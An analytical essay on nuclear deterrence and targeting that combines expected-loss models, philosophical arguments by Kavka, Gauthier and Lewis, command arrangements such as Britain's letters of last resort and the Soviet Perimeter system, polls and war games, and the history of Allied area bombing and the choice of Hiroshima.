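The case for the most terrible threat seems simple. B's leaders should not attack if π*D* > *G*, where *G* is the value of what B would gain by attacking, *D* is the damage they expect from a reply, and π is the probability that the reply will come.

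$$\pi D > G$$

Aiming at cities raises *D*, but it may also lower π. Suppose B's leaders think there is a 60 percent chance that A would carry out a threat to military bases, killing 2 million people, and only a 5 percent chance that A would carry out a threat to cities, killing 20 million. The expected deaths are 1.2 million for the first threat and 1 million for the second, so the threat to cities deters less. It would deter more if B's leaders put the chance at 10 percent, so the answer depends on their own estimate of what A would do.

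The ability to destroy cities can also support a threat against military targets. Stewart (1967), in *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, argued that deterrence depended on the enemy believing that the United States was able and willing to strike first. Stewart wanted weapons that could destroy the enemy's means of retaliation and defences that would protect Americans. Stewart thought both would be stronger if backed by a force that could survive an attack and severely damage the enemy and its economy. In such a plan, enemy cities serve as hostages after the first strike and would be the last targets attacked.

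### When the arsenal is small

A state with few weapons has less choice. Suppose A has only 20 warheads and B still has 400 missiles with one warhead each. If A fires at the silos, it destroys about 16 missiles, leaving 384. In the simple model, this still saves 1.6 million people in A, but only because the model assumes there is always another city for each missile to hit.

Canavan's exponentials give a more realistic answer. If each country has 100 important targets, B's full force would destroy about 98.2 percent of what A values. The 384 missiles left after A strikes B's silos would still destroy about 97.9 percent, so the strike saves almost nothing. If A fires its 20 warheads at B's cities instead, it destroys about 18 percent of what B values. A's leaders would therefore prefer to strike cities at any λ above about 0.02, compared with 0.8 in the earlier example. They could have this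 preference even if they felt the same way about foreign civilians as the leaders of a large nuclear state.

Twenty warheads might deter B quite effectively, because B's leaders would have to ask what they could gain from a war that would be worth losing a fifth of their country. This is the logic of *minimum deterrence*, relying on a small force that could survive an attack and destroy some cities in reply. A small force might also be useful for coercion. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) quotes Walter Slocombe, an under secretary of defense in the Clinton administration, who worried that if the United States had no missile defences, potential aggressors might think they could stop it from honouring its commitments by threatening American cities.

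A small force does not have to aim at cities, however. Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich (2009), in *From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence*, proposed that the United States give up striking enemy nuclear forces and keep its weapons only to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Their plan would have cut the arsenal to 1,000 warheads at first and later to a few hundred. These would be aimed at power plants, oil refineries and metal refineries, chosen to avoid cities. Retaliation doesn't require weapons ready to launch within minutes, so they thought the military could also relax its standards for speed and accuracy.

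They found that a dozen typical warheads could still cause more than a million casualties, although much less powerful weapons would cause far fewer. A government could therefore adopt this policy because it did not want to kill civilians and still expect to kill a great many of them.

### Slowing a rival's recovery

The remaining aim is to slow an enemy's recovery in the decades after the war. If two rivals both expect to survive as states and remain enemies, each may care which rebuilds faster. Either might then consider a refinery worth a warhead even if destroying it would not affect the immediate fighting.

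Suppose that a war leaves a country's economy at a fraction *x* of its former size and that the economy then grows at a steady rate *g*. The time that it takes to recover is

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/x)}{g}$$

An economy reduced to a quarter of its size and growing at 7 percent a year needs about 20 years to regain its former size. Each time further strikes halve what is left, the attacker gains roughly another decade before the victim recovers. Steady growth is an optimistic assumption, since a country without electricity, fuel or a working government might not grow at all for some time.

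The attacker cares about its lead, so it has to count its own losses too. If both countries fall to a quarter of their former size, neither has gained on the other, and both have lost ground to every country that stayed out of the war. A government that thought only about its postwar rank might therefore want to strike neutral countries too. Such strikes would be consistent with its goal, but they would also give it new enemies while it was fighting the old one.

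An attack meant to hinder an enemy's recovery need not aim at people. It would be most efficient against things that are few in number and slow to replace, such as refineries, ports and large power stations. But skilled workers are also slow to replace, and many live near the plants where they work. An attacker determined enough to hinder recovery would have a reason to kill them.

Schelling's reasons for waiting also apply to these targets, since a refinery cannot be used to launch weapons and cannot be moved. A rational state would strike them early only if it saw little prospect of a settlement or expected to lose the weapons it had saved for them.

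### Why hurting the enemy may fail

An attacker that destroys cities gives up the chance of restraint in return, and the model can be used to calculate how much this adds to the attacker's expected losses. After A has fired once at every silo, B has 80 missiles left, and if there is an even chance that B will show restraint, A expects to lose 4 million people. If A fires its last 100 warheads at B's cities, it kills 10 million people, but its own expected loss rises to 8 million because B no longer has a reason for restraint. The attack on cities is therefore worthwhile for A only if λ is greater than 0.4. If there were no chance of restraint, any positive λ would be enough for A to fire at the cities rather than keep the warheads.

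The weight needed falls as B gets weaker. If only 8 of B's missiles had survived, a weight of 0.04 would be enough. A successful disarming strike therefore removes one of the attacker's selfish reasons for sparing cities. The other reason remains, because A can still threaten B's cities to obtain a surrender. But a government that mainly wanted revenge would have less retaliation to fear.

Leaders who value their cities and can still communicate may also refuse to make concessions when those cities are attacked. For the attacks to work as bargaining, the victim must believe that they will continue if it refuses and stop if it agrees. Destroying a city may be good evidence that the attacks will continue, but it gives the victim little reason to believe that they will stop. Leaders who expect to die after surrendering have little personal reason to surrender, however many cities they could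 save.

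## If deterrence fails, would anyone still destroy cities?

A threat to destroy an enemy's cities may prevent a war. If war comes anyway, destroying the cities won't bring back the dead. A government that made the threat only to keep the peace has no obvious reason to carry it out, and an enemy who foresees this may not believe the threat.

This difficulty arises for leaders who would rather leave foreign civilians alive. Leaders who put a positive value on enemy deaths (λ above zero) do not face it, because they would want to retaliate anyway. In the 1970s and 1980s, several philosophers asked what leaders of the first kind should intend before a war and do once it had begun. Their answers matter for prediction because a state whose leaders would never fire on a city can look exactly the same in peacetime as one whose leaders would.

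### A threat worth making but not worth keeping

Suppose country B can kill 40 million people in country A with a single attack. A can retaliate by killing 50 million people in B's cities, which would save nobody. A's leaders count deaths in both countries equally. The chance of an attack is 1 percent if they really intend to retaliate, but 10 percent if they only pretend to, because a spy or a leak may expose the bluff.

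| What A's leaders intend | Chance that B attacks | Deaths if B attacks | Expected deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| To do nothing, while bluffing | 10% | 40 million | 4 million |
| To destroy B's cities | 1% | 90 million | 900,000 |

The real intention reduces expected deaths by 3.1 million. But if B attacks anyway, A's leaders can leave the death toll at 40 million or raise it to 90 million. They formed the intention in order to save lives, and now they would save 50 million by abandoning it.

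The result does not depend on these exact figures. Let *a*₀ be the chance of an attack if A bluffs and *a*₁ the chance if A means it, and let *D*_A and *D*_B be the deaths in each country. Meaning it leads to fewer expected deaths whenever

$$a_1 (D_A + D_B) < a_0 D_A$$

Here *a*₁ has to be below about 4.4 percent. However small it is, retaliation still adds *D*_B to the dead.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka called cases like this "special deterrent situations" in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). In these situations, the defender probably has to intend harm to innocent people to prevent a terrible offence, and the intention would very likely work. The threatened harm is smaller than the harm it would prevent, or about equal to it. If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

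Kavka argued that it can therefore be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most people assume that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult seems nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. But his intention does no good to anyone, whereas a deterrent intention changes what the enemy does, and if it works, nobody has to act on it. A leader might form it without any wish to fire.

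A rational and decent leader can't form the intention to retaliate. A private pledge isn't enough, because the leader knows there will be overwhelming reasons to break it when the time comes. Kavka therefore concluded that such a leader ought to try to become a worse person, one who cares more about retribution than about innocent lives. By the same reasoning, a leader who was already that vengeful would be wrong to reform.

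The natural objection is that bluffing would be easier. Kavka agreed that bluffing would generally be promising, and that real cases of the kind he described would therefore be rare. But a government that was unsure it could keep its secrets could try to form the intention, and bluff if that failed.

### Gauthier's attempt to make retaliation rational

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to remove the conflict by arguing that retaliation could be rational. MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) reconstructs the argument as follows. People sometimes achieve their aims better by adopting a policy and sticking to it than by choosing the best act on each occasion. A policy of retaliation deters only if those who adopt it would follow it, and nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Gauthier concluded that since it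 was rational to adopt the policy, it must also be rational to follow it, provided that the only change is that the threat has failed, which the leaders knew might happen.

On the figures above, A's leaders would then be rational to kill 50 million people, because their policy had cut expected deaths from 4 million to 900,000.

Another philosopher, Mark Vorobej, reversed the argument. Vorobej argued that after the attack, the best policy is not to retaliate, so retaliation is irrational. If nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, then the original intention to retaliate was irrational too. Gauthier could answer that A's leaders had already considered the possibility of failure when they chose the policy, and that reconsidering it now would count the same harm twice. MacIntosh finds this unconvincing because the policy could still prevent an attack when the leaders chose it, but now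 it can only cause more deaths.

MacIntosh still thinks retaliation can be rational, but for a different reason. If A's leaders want as few deaths as possible, and wanting revenge would lead to fewer, then they ought to come to want it. In the exchange model, they should raise their own λ. They would then have a reason to fire if the threat failed. This is close to Kavka's advice to become a worse person, and it has the same practical drawback, since few people can start wanting something merely because wanting it would be useful.

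Gauthier later gave up much of his position. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) uses the example of two farmers who share a lane. One threatens to let it fall into disrepair if the other stops helping to maintain it. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves both of them worse off than if one farmer did all the work. Gauthier now thought it rational to honour a commitment only if doing so left one better off than never having made it, and carrying out a single failed threat normally doesn't.

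A policy of making many threats can be rational even if one of them fails. A firm that always answers price cuts with its own may lose money in one price war and still be better off over the years. But Gauthier makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats, where one failure would outweigh everything the policy could ever have gained. A threat to destroy cities seems to be one of these. In the example, A's leaders expect 4 million deaths in each crisis if they only bluff, while an attack followed by retaliation kills 90 million. Even if the threat had worked in every earlier crisis, a failure before the twenty-third would leave more people dead than they would expect from bluffing every time. On this later view, a rational government could not sincerely threaten to destroy cities if it expected ruin in return.

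### Lewis on what a president could know

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), David Lewis agreed with Kavka that it could be right to form an intention and wrong to fulfil it. He saw no contradiction, because forming the intention and retaliating are different acts that can be judged separately. But he thought the paradox had nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence, because it requires leaders who know that retaliation would be useless, and he thought no leader could know that.

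Lewis asked what a president would know after a large attack. The president would have reports of many explosions and rough locations for some of them, but probably wouldn't know how powerful they were, which way the wind was blowing, or how many people would later die of disease and hunger. No one would know whether the worst was over. A counterattack might be pointless, or it might destroy missiles that the enemy had not yet fired or persuade the enemy to stop. Lewis thought that launching one could be a reasonable gamble, though he stressed that it might provoke a further attack and would kill vast numbers of people who had no say in the war.

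Lewis concluded that leaders should intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it might do some good. He thought this would deter an enemy well enough. In the example, suppose that A intends to strike only B's remaining weapons, and that this would kill 5 million bystanders. Even if the strike saved nobody in A, an attack would lead to 45 million deaths instead of 90 million. Expected deaths would then be the same as under the threat to cities if the chance of an attack were 2 percent, and fewer if it were lower. If the strike also saved lives in A, the chance of an attack could be somewhat higher than 2 percent without making expected deaths any greater than under the threat to cities. Lewis's case therefore depends on whether B would be almost as afraid of a limited reply as of losing its cities.

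He defended that assumption in *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT* (1986), a short version of the essay he published in 1989 as *Finite Counterforce*. Lewis argued that the existence of nuclear weapons deters a cautious enemy, whatever their owner says or plans, just as a tiger in a house deters a burglar who cannot be sure what it will do. A state could therefore buy the small, survivable arsenal favoured by supporters of mutual assured destruction (hence "MADman") and never intend to use it on cities. If war came, it should fire its remaining weapons at enemy forces and accept a less effective attack to spare bystanders. Lewis wanted leaders to value enemy lives, but less than those of their own side, which in the exchange model means a λ between −1 and 0.

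Kavka and the philosopher Anthony Kenny suspected that such a policy must still depend on an intention to destroy cities, because something has to deter the enemy from an all-out attack. Lewis replied that deterring an all-out attack did not require that intention either. A president under such an attack could not tell that it was all-out, and would still choose a counterattack in the hope that it might help.

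Lewis acknowledged that the Pentagon had plans for "massive attack options", but he warned against treating plans as intentions, because planners produce many options and a frightening plan may deter even if nobody means to use it. His warning is reasonable, but a president who has to choose from prepared options could still use a plan that nobody had intended to use.

The ignorance Lewis describes can also make a strike easier to justify, because a leader who cannot know that it would be useless can find a hopeful reason for almost any target. Lewis suggested that destroying resources that could help the enemy dominate the postwar world might be useful, and many such resources are in cities. His argument makes leaders less likely to give pure revenge as their reason for firing, but it does much less to rule out strikes that kill the same people for a different reason.

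Lewis also assumed a cautious enemy. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un would be cautious, because they surround themselves with yes-men and can act on their own grievances and delusions. Like Payne's group, he expects them to care more about their own power and survival than about their cities. He adds that they might dismiss a threat to cities as a bluff, so he doesn't conclude that the United States should make one.

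### Taking the choice away from the leader

Brams and Kilgour (1985) thought Gauthier's original reasoning made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed retaliation. A government could try to make such a commitment in either of two ways Kavka mentioned, by handing control to people known to want revenge or by building a machine that retaliates automatically. Real governments have made similar arrangements, though usually to keep retaliation possible after their leaders die. As far as outsiders know, none of the arrangements below makes an attack on cities certain.

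#### British letters of last resort

Only the prime minister can order a British nuclear launch, but in a crisis he or she may name deputies to decide if the prime minister is killed. Each new prime minister also writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government and enough of its communications to make an ordinary firing order doubtful. John Gower describes the arrangement in *United Kingdom: Nuclear Weapon Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), drawing on his experience as a submarine commander and later a senior official at the Ministry of Defence. The government did not publicly confirm the arrangement until 2008.

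The commander opens the letter only after a long series of checks indicates that such an attack may have taken place. The submarine can then fire without help from land. British missiles have no locks that need a code from outside, and Gower infers that each boat carries all the information it needs to attack a wide range of possible enemies. In peacetime the missiles have no assigned targets and are at several days' notice to fire.

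The public does not know what any prime minister has written in the letters to submarine captains. According to the UK Defence Journal, the main choices are to retaliate, to hold back, to leave the decision to the commander, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. In 2016 the Guardian gave a similar list, which included sailing to Australia. The Ministry of Defence said in July 2026 that it held no documents showing whether those were the options (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). The government does not appear to keep old letters, so historians may never learn what they said. None of the reported options specifies a target, so "retaliate" could mean striking a naval base or a capital city.

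The letter's secrecy makes bluffing much easier than Kavka feared. As long as nobody else reads it, a prime minister who orders the commander not to fire deters an enemy just as well as one who orders retaliation. Gower similarly argues that an enemy cannot rule out retaliation, whatever the prime minister has written.

At least one British minister bluffed. Denis Healey, defence secretary in the 1960s, was one of the prime minister's deputies for nuclear retaliation. During exercises he repeatedly pretended to authorise the launch of Britain's nuclear bombers, although he had privately decided not to do it in a real war. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said he would have given the order, but foreign governments had no easy way to know that the two men differed.

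#### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. The journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on accounts from people who had worked on it, including the retired officer Valery Yarynich. Soviet leaders could activate the system in a crisis. If a small crew in a deep bunker then lost contact with the leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, the crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the nuclear forces.

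Soviet designers considered making Perimeter fully automatic, but the version that entered service in the mid-1980s left the last step to the crew. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. Public accounts contain much more about how it would send the launch order than about where the missiles would land.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, even though a system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Yarynich thought it helped to restrain Soviet leaders, because if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether a warning was false instead of firing at once. Perimeter may therefore have made a mistaken war less likely, while making retaliation harder to call off once the leaders were dead.

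#### Delegated authority

Governments have also given officers permission to fire. When bombers carried Britain's main nuclear force, the head of RAF Strike Command could authorise its use in extreme circumstances, according to Gower. Declassified American documents show that President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders similar authority in the late 1950s, in case of an attack in which they could not reach the president in time. Later instructions provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared in an attack, even a conventional or accidental one. President Johnson changed these instructions in October 1968.

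An officer acting under such instructions would not have needed to hate anyone, because the instructions already included the decision to strike two countries. Delegation does not have to lead to attacks on cities, though. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, but it names the hostile forces and their command as the targets.

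Under these arrangements, retaliation depends less on what leaders feel after an attack and more on what they or their planners wrote down before it. Some human judgement remains, because a submarine commander has to decide that Britain has been destroyed before opening the letter, and Perimeter's crew could presumably have refused to launch.

### Would they want revenge?

Some philosophers doubt that a fully rational person could want revenge that is both senseless and destructive. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon, 1996) describes the idea behind this doubt, that rationality may require more than serving whatever aims one has. The exchange model assumes it requires only that. The disagreement matters little for prediction, because leaders who want revenge may take it whether or not philosophers call them rational.

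Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argued in *"Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It"* (2017) that leaders probably would want revenge. They argued that humans evolved this desire because people known to hit back were less likely to become victims, and that it persists even when hitting back does more harm than good. This would explain why nuclear threats are believable despite the paradox, since an enemy expects an injured leader to be angry rather than to weigh the consequences afresh. Leaders would then already have the vengeful character that Kavka thought a good leader might have to cultivate.

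Revenge is a plausible motive for retaliation, but it need not be directed at cities. A furious leader might want to kill the people who ordered the attack, or destroy the base that launched it. Lewis saw vengefulness as inseparable from love of one's country and would not condemn it in itself, but he objected to nuclear revenge on Soviet cities because it would mostly kill people who obeyed their government out of fear. Surveys can provide some evidence of whether an attacked population would distinguish such people from the leaders responsible.

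### What Americans told pollsters

In July 2015, the polling company YouGov asked a representative sample of American adults about an imaginary war with Iran. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino designed the experiment and published the results in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In the story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but the invasion stalls. The president can keep fighting and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the Iranian government into surrender. Sagan and Valentino varied how many Iranian civilians the bomb would kill.

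| Iranian civilians killed | Preferred the nuclear strike | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | about 56% | about 59% |
| 2 million | about 48% | about 60% |

A respondent who preferred the strike in the first version, and believed it would end the war, accepted five Iranian civilian deaths for each American soldier saved. In the second version the ratio was a hundred to one. In the exchange model, that choice implies a λ of at least −0.01 for Iranian civilians, which gives their lives almost no weight. Supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favour the strike, which suggests that a wish to punish played some part.

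In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel about strikes on terrorists. Many respondents in all four countries, not only Americans, would support a nuclear strike if it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. Weiner (2023) describes people who support using nuclear weapons in specific circumstances even though they see them as a threat to humanity.

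Neither experiment tested support for destroying a city purely out of revenge. The bomb on Mashhad was meant to end a war and save soldiers, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The results are better evidence that many people would tolerate the deliberate killing of foreign civilians for a military gain than that they would demand it when there was nothing to gain. Losing an American city might increase support for destroying an Iranian one, though fear of losing a second American city might reduce it.

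### What officials did in games

Officials playing war games have tended to be more cautious. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts played national leaders. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all.

In a more recent war game, some officials showed the same caution, but others showed much less. In 2016, senior Obama administration officials played out a crisis in which Russia fired a single nuclear missile at a NATO airbase in the Baltic states. Sagan reports that one group, including Avril Haines and Colin Kahl, chose a conventional strike on Russian forces. Other senior officials preferred to fire nuclear weapons at military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack.

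The second group wanted to punish someone, or at least to show that a nuclear attack would bring a nuclear reply, and it targeted a country that had done nothing. But it did not target a city, which fits the logic of limited retaliation.

The surveys and the games disagree partly because they put people in different situations. Sagan and Valentino gave respondents two options, one of which was presented as ending the war. Unlike someone filling in a survey at home, an official in a game can usually invent a third option, has to deal with the other team's next move, and has colleagues in the room who may remember years later who proposed bombing Belarus.

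War games and surveys are both weak evidence about the situations where revenge is most likely. Players in a game can feel time pressure and embarrassment, but not grief, because they know their families are safe. The 2016 game also began with one missile fired at an airbase, not with the loss of Chicago. Surveys are a poor guide to what a president would order, though they suggest that public disgust might not stop a president who wanted to destroy a city.

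The officials' restraint is reasonably good evidence about the first days of a limited war, when leaders still have cities to protect and can debate their choices with advisers. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen after an attack on their own cities. By then the leader may be dead, and the decision may rest with a deputy, a submarine commander or a crew in a bunker, working from orders that someone else wrote in peacetime.

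## When have states attacked civilians in past wars?

No government has fought a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed enemy, so the closest evidence about how leaders choose targets comes from other wars. States have often attacked civilians deliberately in those wars, but in many cases they began with military targets and turned to civilians later, when the fighting dragged on or their weapons could not hit anything smaller than a city.

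### From factories to cities

In the winter of 1922–23, when bombers were still primitive, jurists from six countries met in The Hague and drafted rules for air warfare. The draft banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians. Away from the battlefield, it also banned attacks on military targets that could be hit only by indiscriminately bombing the civilians around them. No government ratified the rules, but Gray's *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off* finds that British air officials took the legal questions seriously. Senior Royal Air Force (RAF) officers thought Britain should not be the first to bomb without restriction, although they expected it to happen eventually.

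Britain avoided bombing civilians in the first months of the Second World War, when its bombers mostly attacked ships and dropped leaflets over German towns. On 24 August 1940, German bombs fell on central London, probably by mistake. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night, and in September the Luftwaffe began its long campaign against London. That December, a month after German bombers devastated Coventry, the RAF attacked Mannheim. Interviewed by Rees in *Morality of British area bombing*, the historian Tami Biddle calls this the first British raid to target a city itself.

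British bombers flew at night because German fighters shot down too many of them by day, but at night their crews could seldom find a factory. In August 1941 a civil servant, David Butt, checked the crews' claims against photographs taken from the aircraft. He found that only one in ten of the bombers that attacked targets in the industrial Ruhr had come within five miles of them, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

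A circle with a radius of five miles covers about 79 square miles. If a tenth of the bombs fell evenly across such a circle and the rest fell outside it, about one bomb in 3,000 would hit a factory covering a quarter of a square mile, and one in 40 would hit a built-up area of 20 square miles.

In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially industrial workers. According to *Area bombing*, which quotes the directive, the British government would have considered such an order illegal before the war. Arthur Harris took over Bomber Command eight days later, and officials began to write about "de-housing" German workers. This change in targeting resembles the one in Canavan's 60-warhead model when the enemy disperses its launchers.

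Poor aim explains the start of area bombing better than its continuation. Radio aids and better tactics had made British bombers much more accurate by 1944, but Harris went on attacking cities. Raids killed about 37,000 people in Hamburg in July 1943 and up to 25,000 in Dresden in February 1945. Estimates of German civilian deaths from Allied bombing range from about 350,000 to 600,000. American bombers in Europe officially aimed at factories, railways and oil plants, but they often bombed by radar through cloud, and many of their bombs fell on the surrounding city.

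American bombing of Japan changed more abruptly. The first B-29 raids from the Mariana Islands targeted aircraft factories from high altitude, where strong winds and cloud made bombing inaccurate. General Curtis LeMay, who took command in January 1945, had the bombers fly low at night and drop incendiaries. On the night of 9–10 March they burned about 16 square miles of Tokyo. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that almost 84,000 people died, and other estimates exceed 100,000.

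Secretary of War Henry Stimson had been promised that the air force would use only precision bombing in Japan. On 1 June he asked its commander, General Henry Arnold, about press accounts of a raid on Tokyo. Arnold answered that the air force was trying to limit the harm to civilians, but that Japan had scattered its industry in small workshops among workers' homes, so it could not destroy the workshops without destroying the homes. Five weeks earlier, the minutes of a meeting on atomic targets had described the air force's policy as bombing out cities with the aim of "not leaving one stone lying on the other". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, quotes the minutes and a record of Stimson's exchange with Arnold on his blog, Restricted Data.

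Arnold's explanation was partly true, since small workshops did make parts for the large factories. It is also an early example of the co-location problem, in which a planner can cite a military purpose for a raid that burns down a residential district.

### Choosing Hiroshima

Officials in Washington at first discussed using the atomic bomb against a military target. According to Malloy's *‘The Rules of Civilized Warfare’*, the assumption that it would be used on cities apparently arose in 1943–44 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. The Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists, met there on 10 and 11 May 1945. It considered important targets in urban areas more than three miles across. The targets also had to be vulnerable to blast and unlikely to be attacked by conventional bombers before August. The committee's minutes give its reasons for considering each city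 (Target Committee, 1945).

| City | The committee's reasons | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | A million people; industry moving in from bombed cities; an "intellectual center" | Stimson removed it from the list |
| Hiroshima | Army depot and port in an industrial city; hills that might focus the blast | Atomic bomb, 6 August |
| Yokohama | Aircraft plants, docks and oil refineries | Incendiary raid, 29 May |
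| Kokura | A large arsenal with city around it | First choice on 9 August, but the crew could not see it |
| Niigata | A port of growing importance, with machine tools and oil | On the final list, never attacked with an atomic bomb |

The committee wanted the bomb's first use to have the greatest possible psychological effect on Japan and to be spectacular enough for the rest of the world to recognise the weapon's importance. It thought the people of Kyoto were especially able to appreciate that significance. It allowed for military targets, but agreed that any small one should lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the crew missed. It also chose a burst height suited to a pressure of five pounds per square inch, which is enough to wreck houses. Destroying hardened structures would have required a lower burst.

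General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested on 29 May that the first bomb might be used on a purely military target such as a naval base. History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015) describes him as the only high-level official whose doubts about hitting cities were recorded before Hiroshima. On 31 May the Interim Committee, a group of senior advisers under Stimson, chose a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes the historian Barton Bernstein's view that this was an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the target was neither wholly military nor wholly civilian.

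Byun and Carson (2025), in *Performative Violence and the Spectacular Debut of the Atomic Bomb*, argue that American leaders wanted a lethal spectacle. Officials also considered a harmless demonstration, a warning several days ahead and an attack on a city with more symbolic value. Byun and Carson say officials rejected these options because they expected the Soviet Union to have stronger conventional forces after the war, and doubted that foreigners would grasp the bomb's power unless it destroyed an intact city. If they are right, the United States killed the people of Hiroshima partly to impress governments it was not fighting, and not only to destroy Japan's factories or force its surrender.

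Kyoto escaped the atomic bomb because one senior official, Stimson, kept objecting. On 30 May he told General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, that he did not want the city bombed, and Groves tried repeatedly to change his mind. Kyoto had war industry, including a new factory that could reportedly build 400 aircraft engines a month, but Stimson spoke of the city's importance to Japanese culture. On 24 July he also told President Truman that destroying it might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union after the war, and Truman emphatically agreed.

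The order went out the next day. It listed Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as targets and allowed additional bombs to be used without further orders (Malloy, 2023). That same day, Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one".

Many historians have read this entry as self-deception or as a note for posterity. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), thinks Truman meant it. Stimson had contrasted Kyoto with Hiroshima, and Wellerstein thinks this left Truman believing that Hiroshima was a military installation. The drafts of Truman's radio address of 9 August offer some support, since several called Hiroshima "purely a military base" (Wellerstein, *A "purely military" target?*, 2018). Truman saw an aerial photograph of the ruined city on 8 August, and the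 speech he gave the next evening omitted the word "purely". Fewer than 10 percent of the casualties at Hiroshima were military.

In an interview with Thomas (2026), published as *Q&A*, Wellerstein said he had seen no evidence from 1945 that Truman was shown the final strike order. He does not claim that his reading is definitive, and it depends on a few documents about what Truman was thinking. But Truman's behaviour did change. On 10 August he told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because he disliked the idea of killing "all those kids". A third bomb would have been ready within about a week. Conventional raids continued, and B-29s burned two more Japanese cities on the night of 14 August.

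*Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* (von Hippel 2023) gives an estimate of 220,000 civilians dead in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945, while low estimates are around 110,000. Dill and Sagan, in *Introduction*, point out that Groves, who knew exactly what the targets were, later wrote that the aim was to affect the Japanese people's will to fight. They also see a strong desire for revenge in Truman's speech of 9 August, which justified the bomb partly by recalling Pearl Harbor and the mistreatment of American prisoners. Coercion, display and revenge were all reasons to choose the same kind of target, so we can't tell from the choice of Hiroshima how much each of them mattered.

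### What statistics add

The bombing campaigns of the Second World War could be exceptions. Two statistical studies from 2006 looked for patterns across many wars.

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) examined interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 and found two main predictors of attacks on civilians. The first was desperation to win and to reduce losses in a long war of attrition, which leads governments to target the enemy's civilians in the hope of making the enemy quit. The second was an intention to annex territory, because civilians living there may threaten the invading army or rebel later. Downes supported the first explanation with a case study of Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which tried to starve the population.

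A government can be desperate in this sense even when it is winning. The United States was winning easily in 1945, but it expected to lose many soldiers if it had to invade Japan.

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. They estimated how many civilians each side killed intentionally, then regressed the logarithm of that number on features of the state and the war. Taking the logarithm kept a few enormous massacres from dominating the results. They measured a strategy by the percentage of the war a state spent using it. The Boers, for example, scored 70 for guerrilla warfare because they fought as guerrillas for about 70 percent of their war against Britain. The study divided the world wars into separate fronts, and the results held when all of those fronts were left out.

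They found that states killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars with expansive aims. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer civilians than other states, even when their opponents had also signed. Ethnic and religious differences between the two sides didn't explain the killing either.

| Study | Wars | Outcome | Main predictors |
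|---|---|---|---|
| Downes (2006) | 1816–2003 | Whether a state victimised civilians | Desperation in wars of attrition; plans to annex land |
| Valentino and colleagues | 1900–2003 | Number of civilians killed intentionally | Attrition or counterinsurgency; expansive aims; long duration |

The studies used different data and measured different things, but they largely agree except about democracy. Valentino and colleagues found that a state's type of government made no difference. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants, and that they killed more in wars of attrition than in other wars. This may be because elected leaders fear voters' anger over dead soldiers more than over dead foreigners.

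Some of these results are weaker than they look. A long war gives both sides more time to kill civilians, so duration would predict deaths even if neither side grew more ruthless. For most of the twentieth century no treaty contained detailed rules on bombing, so the result on treaties does not show that law is useless. The death counts are also unreliable. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's later book, remarks that historians do not know the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million.

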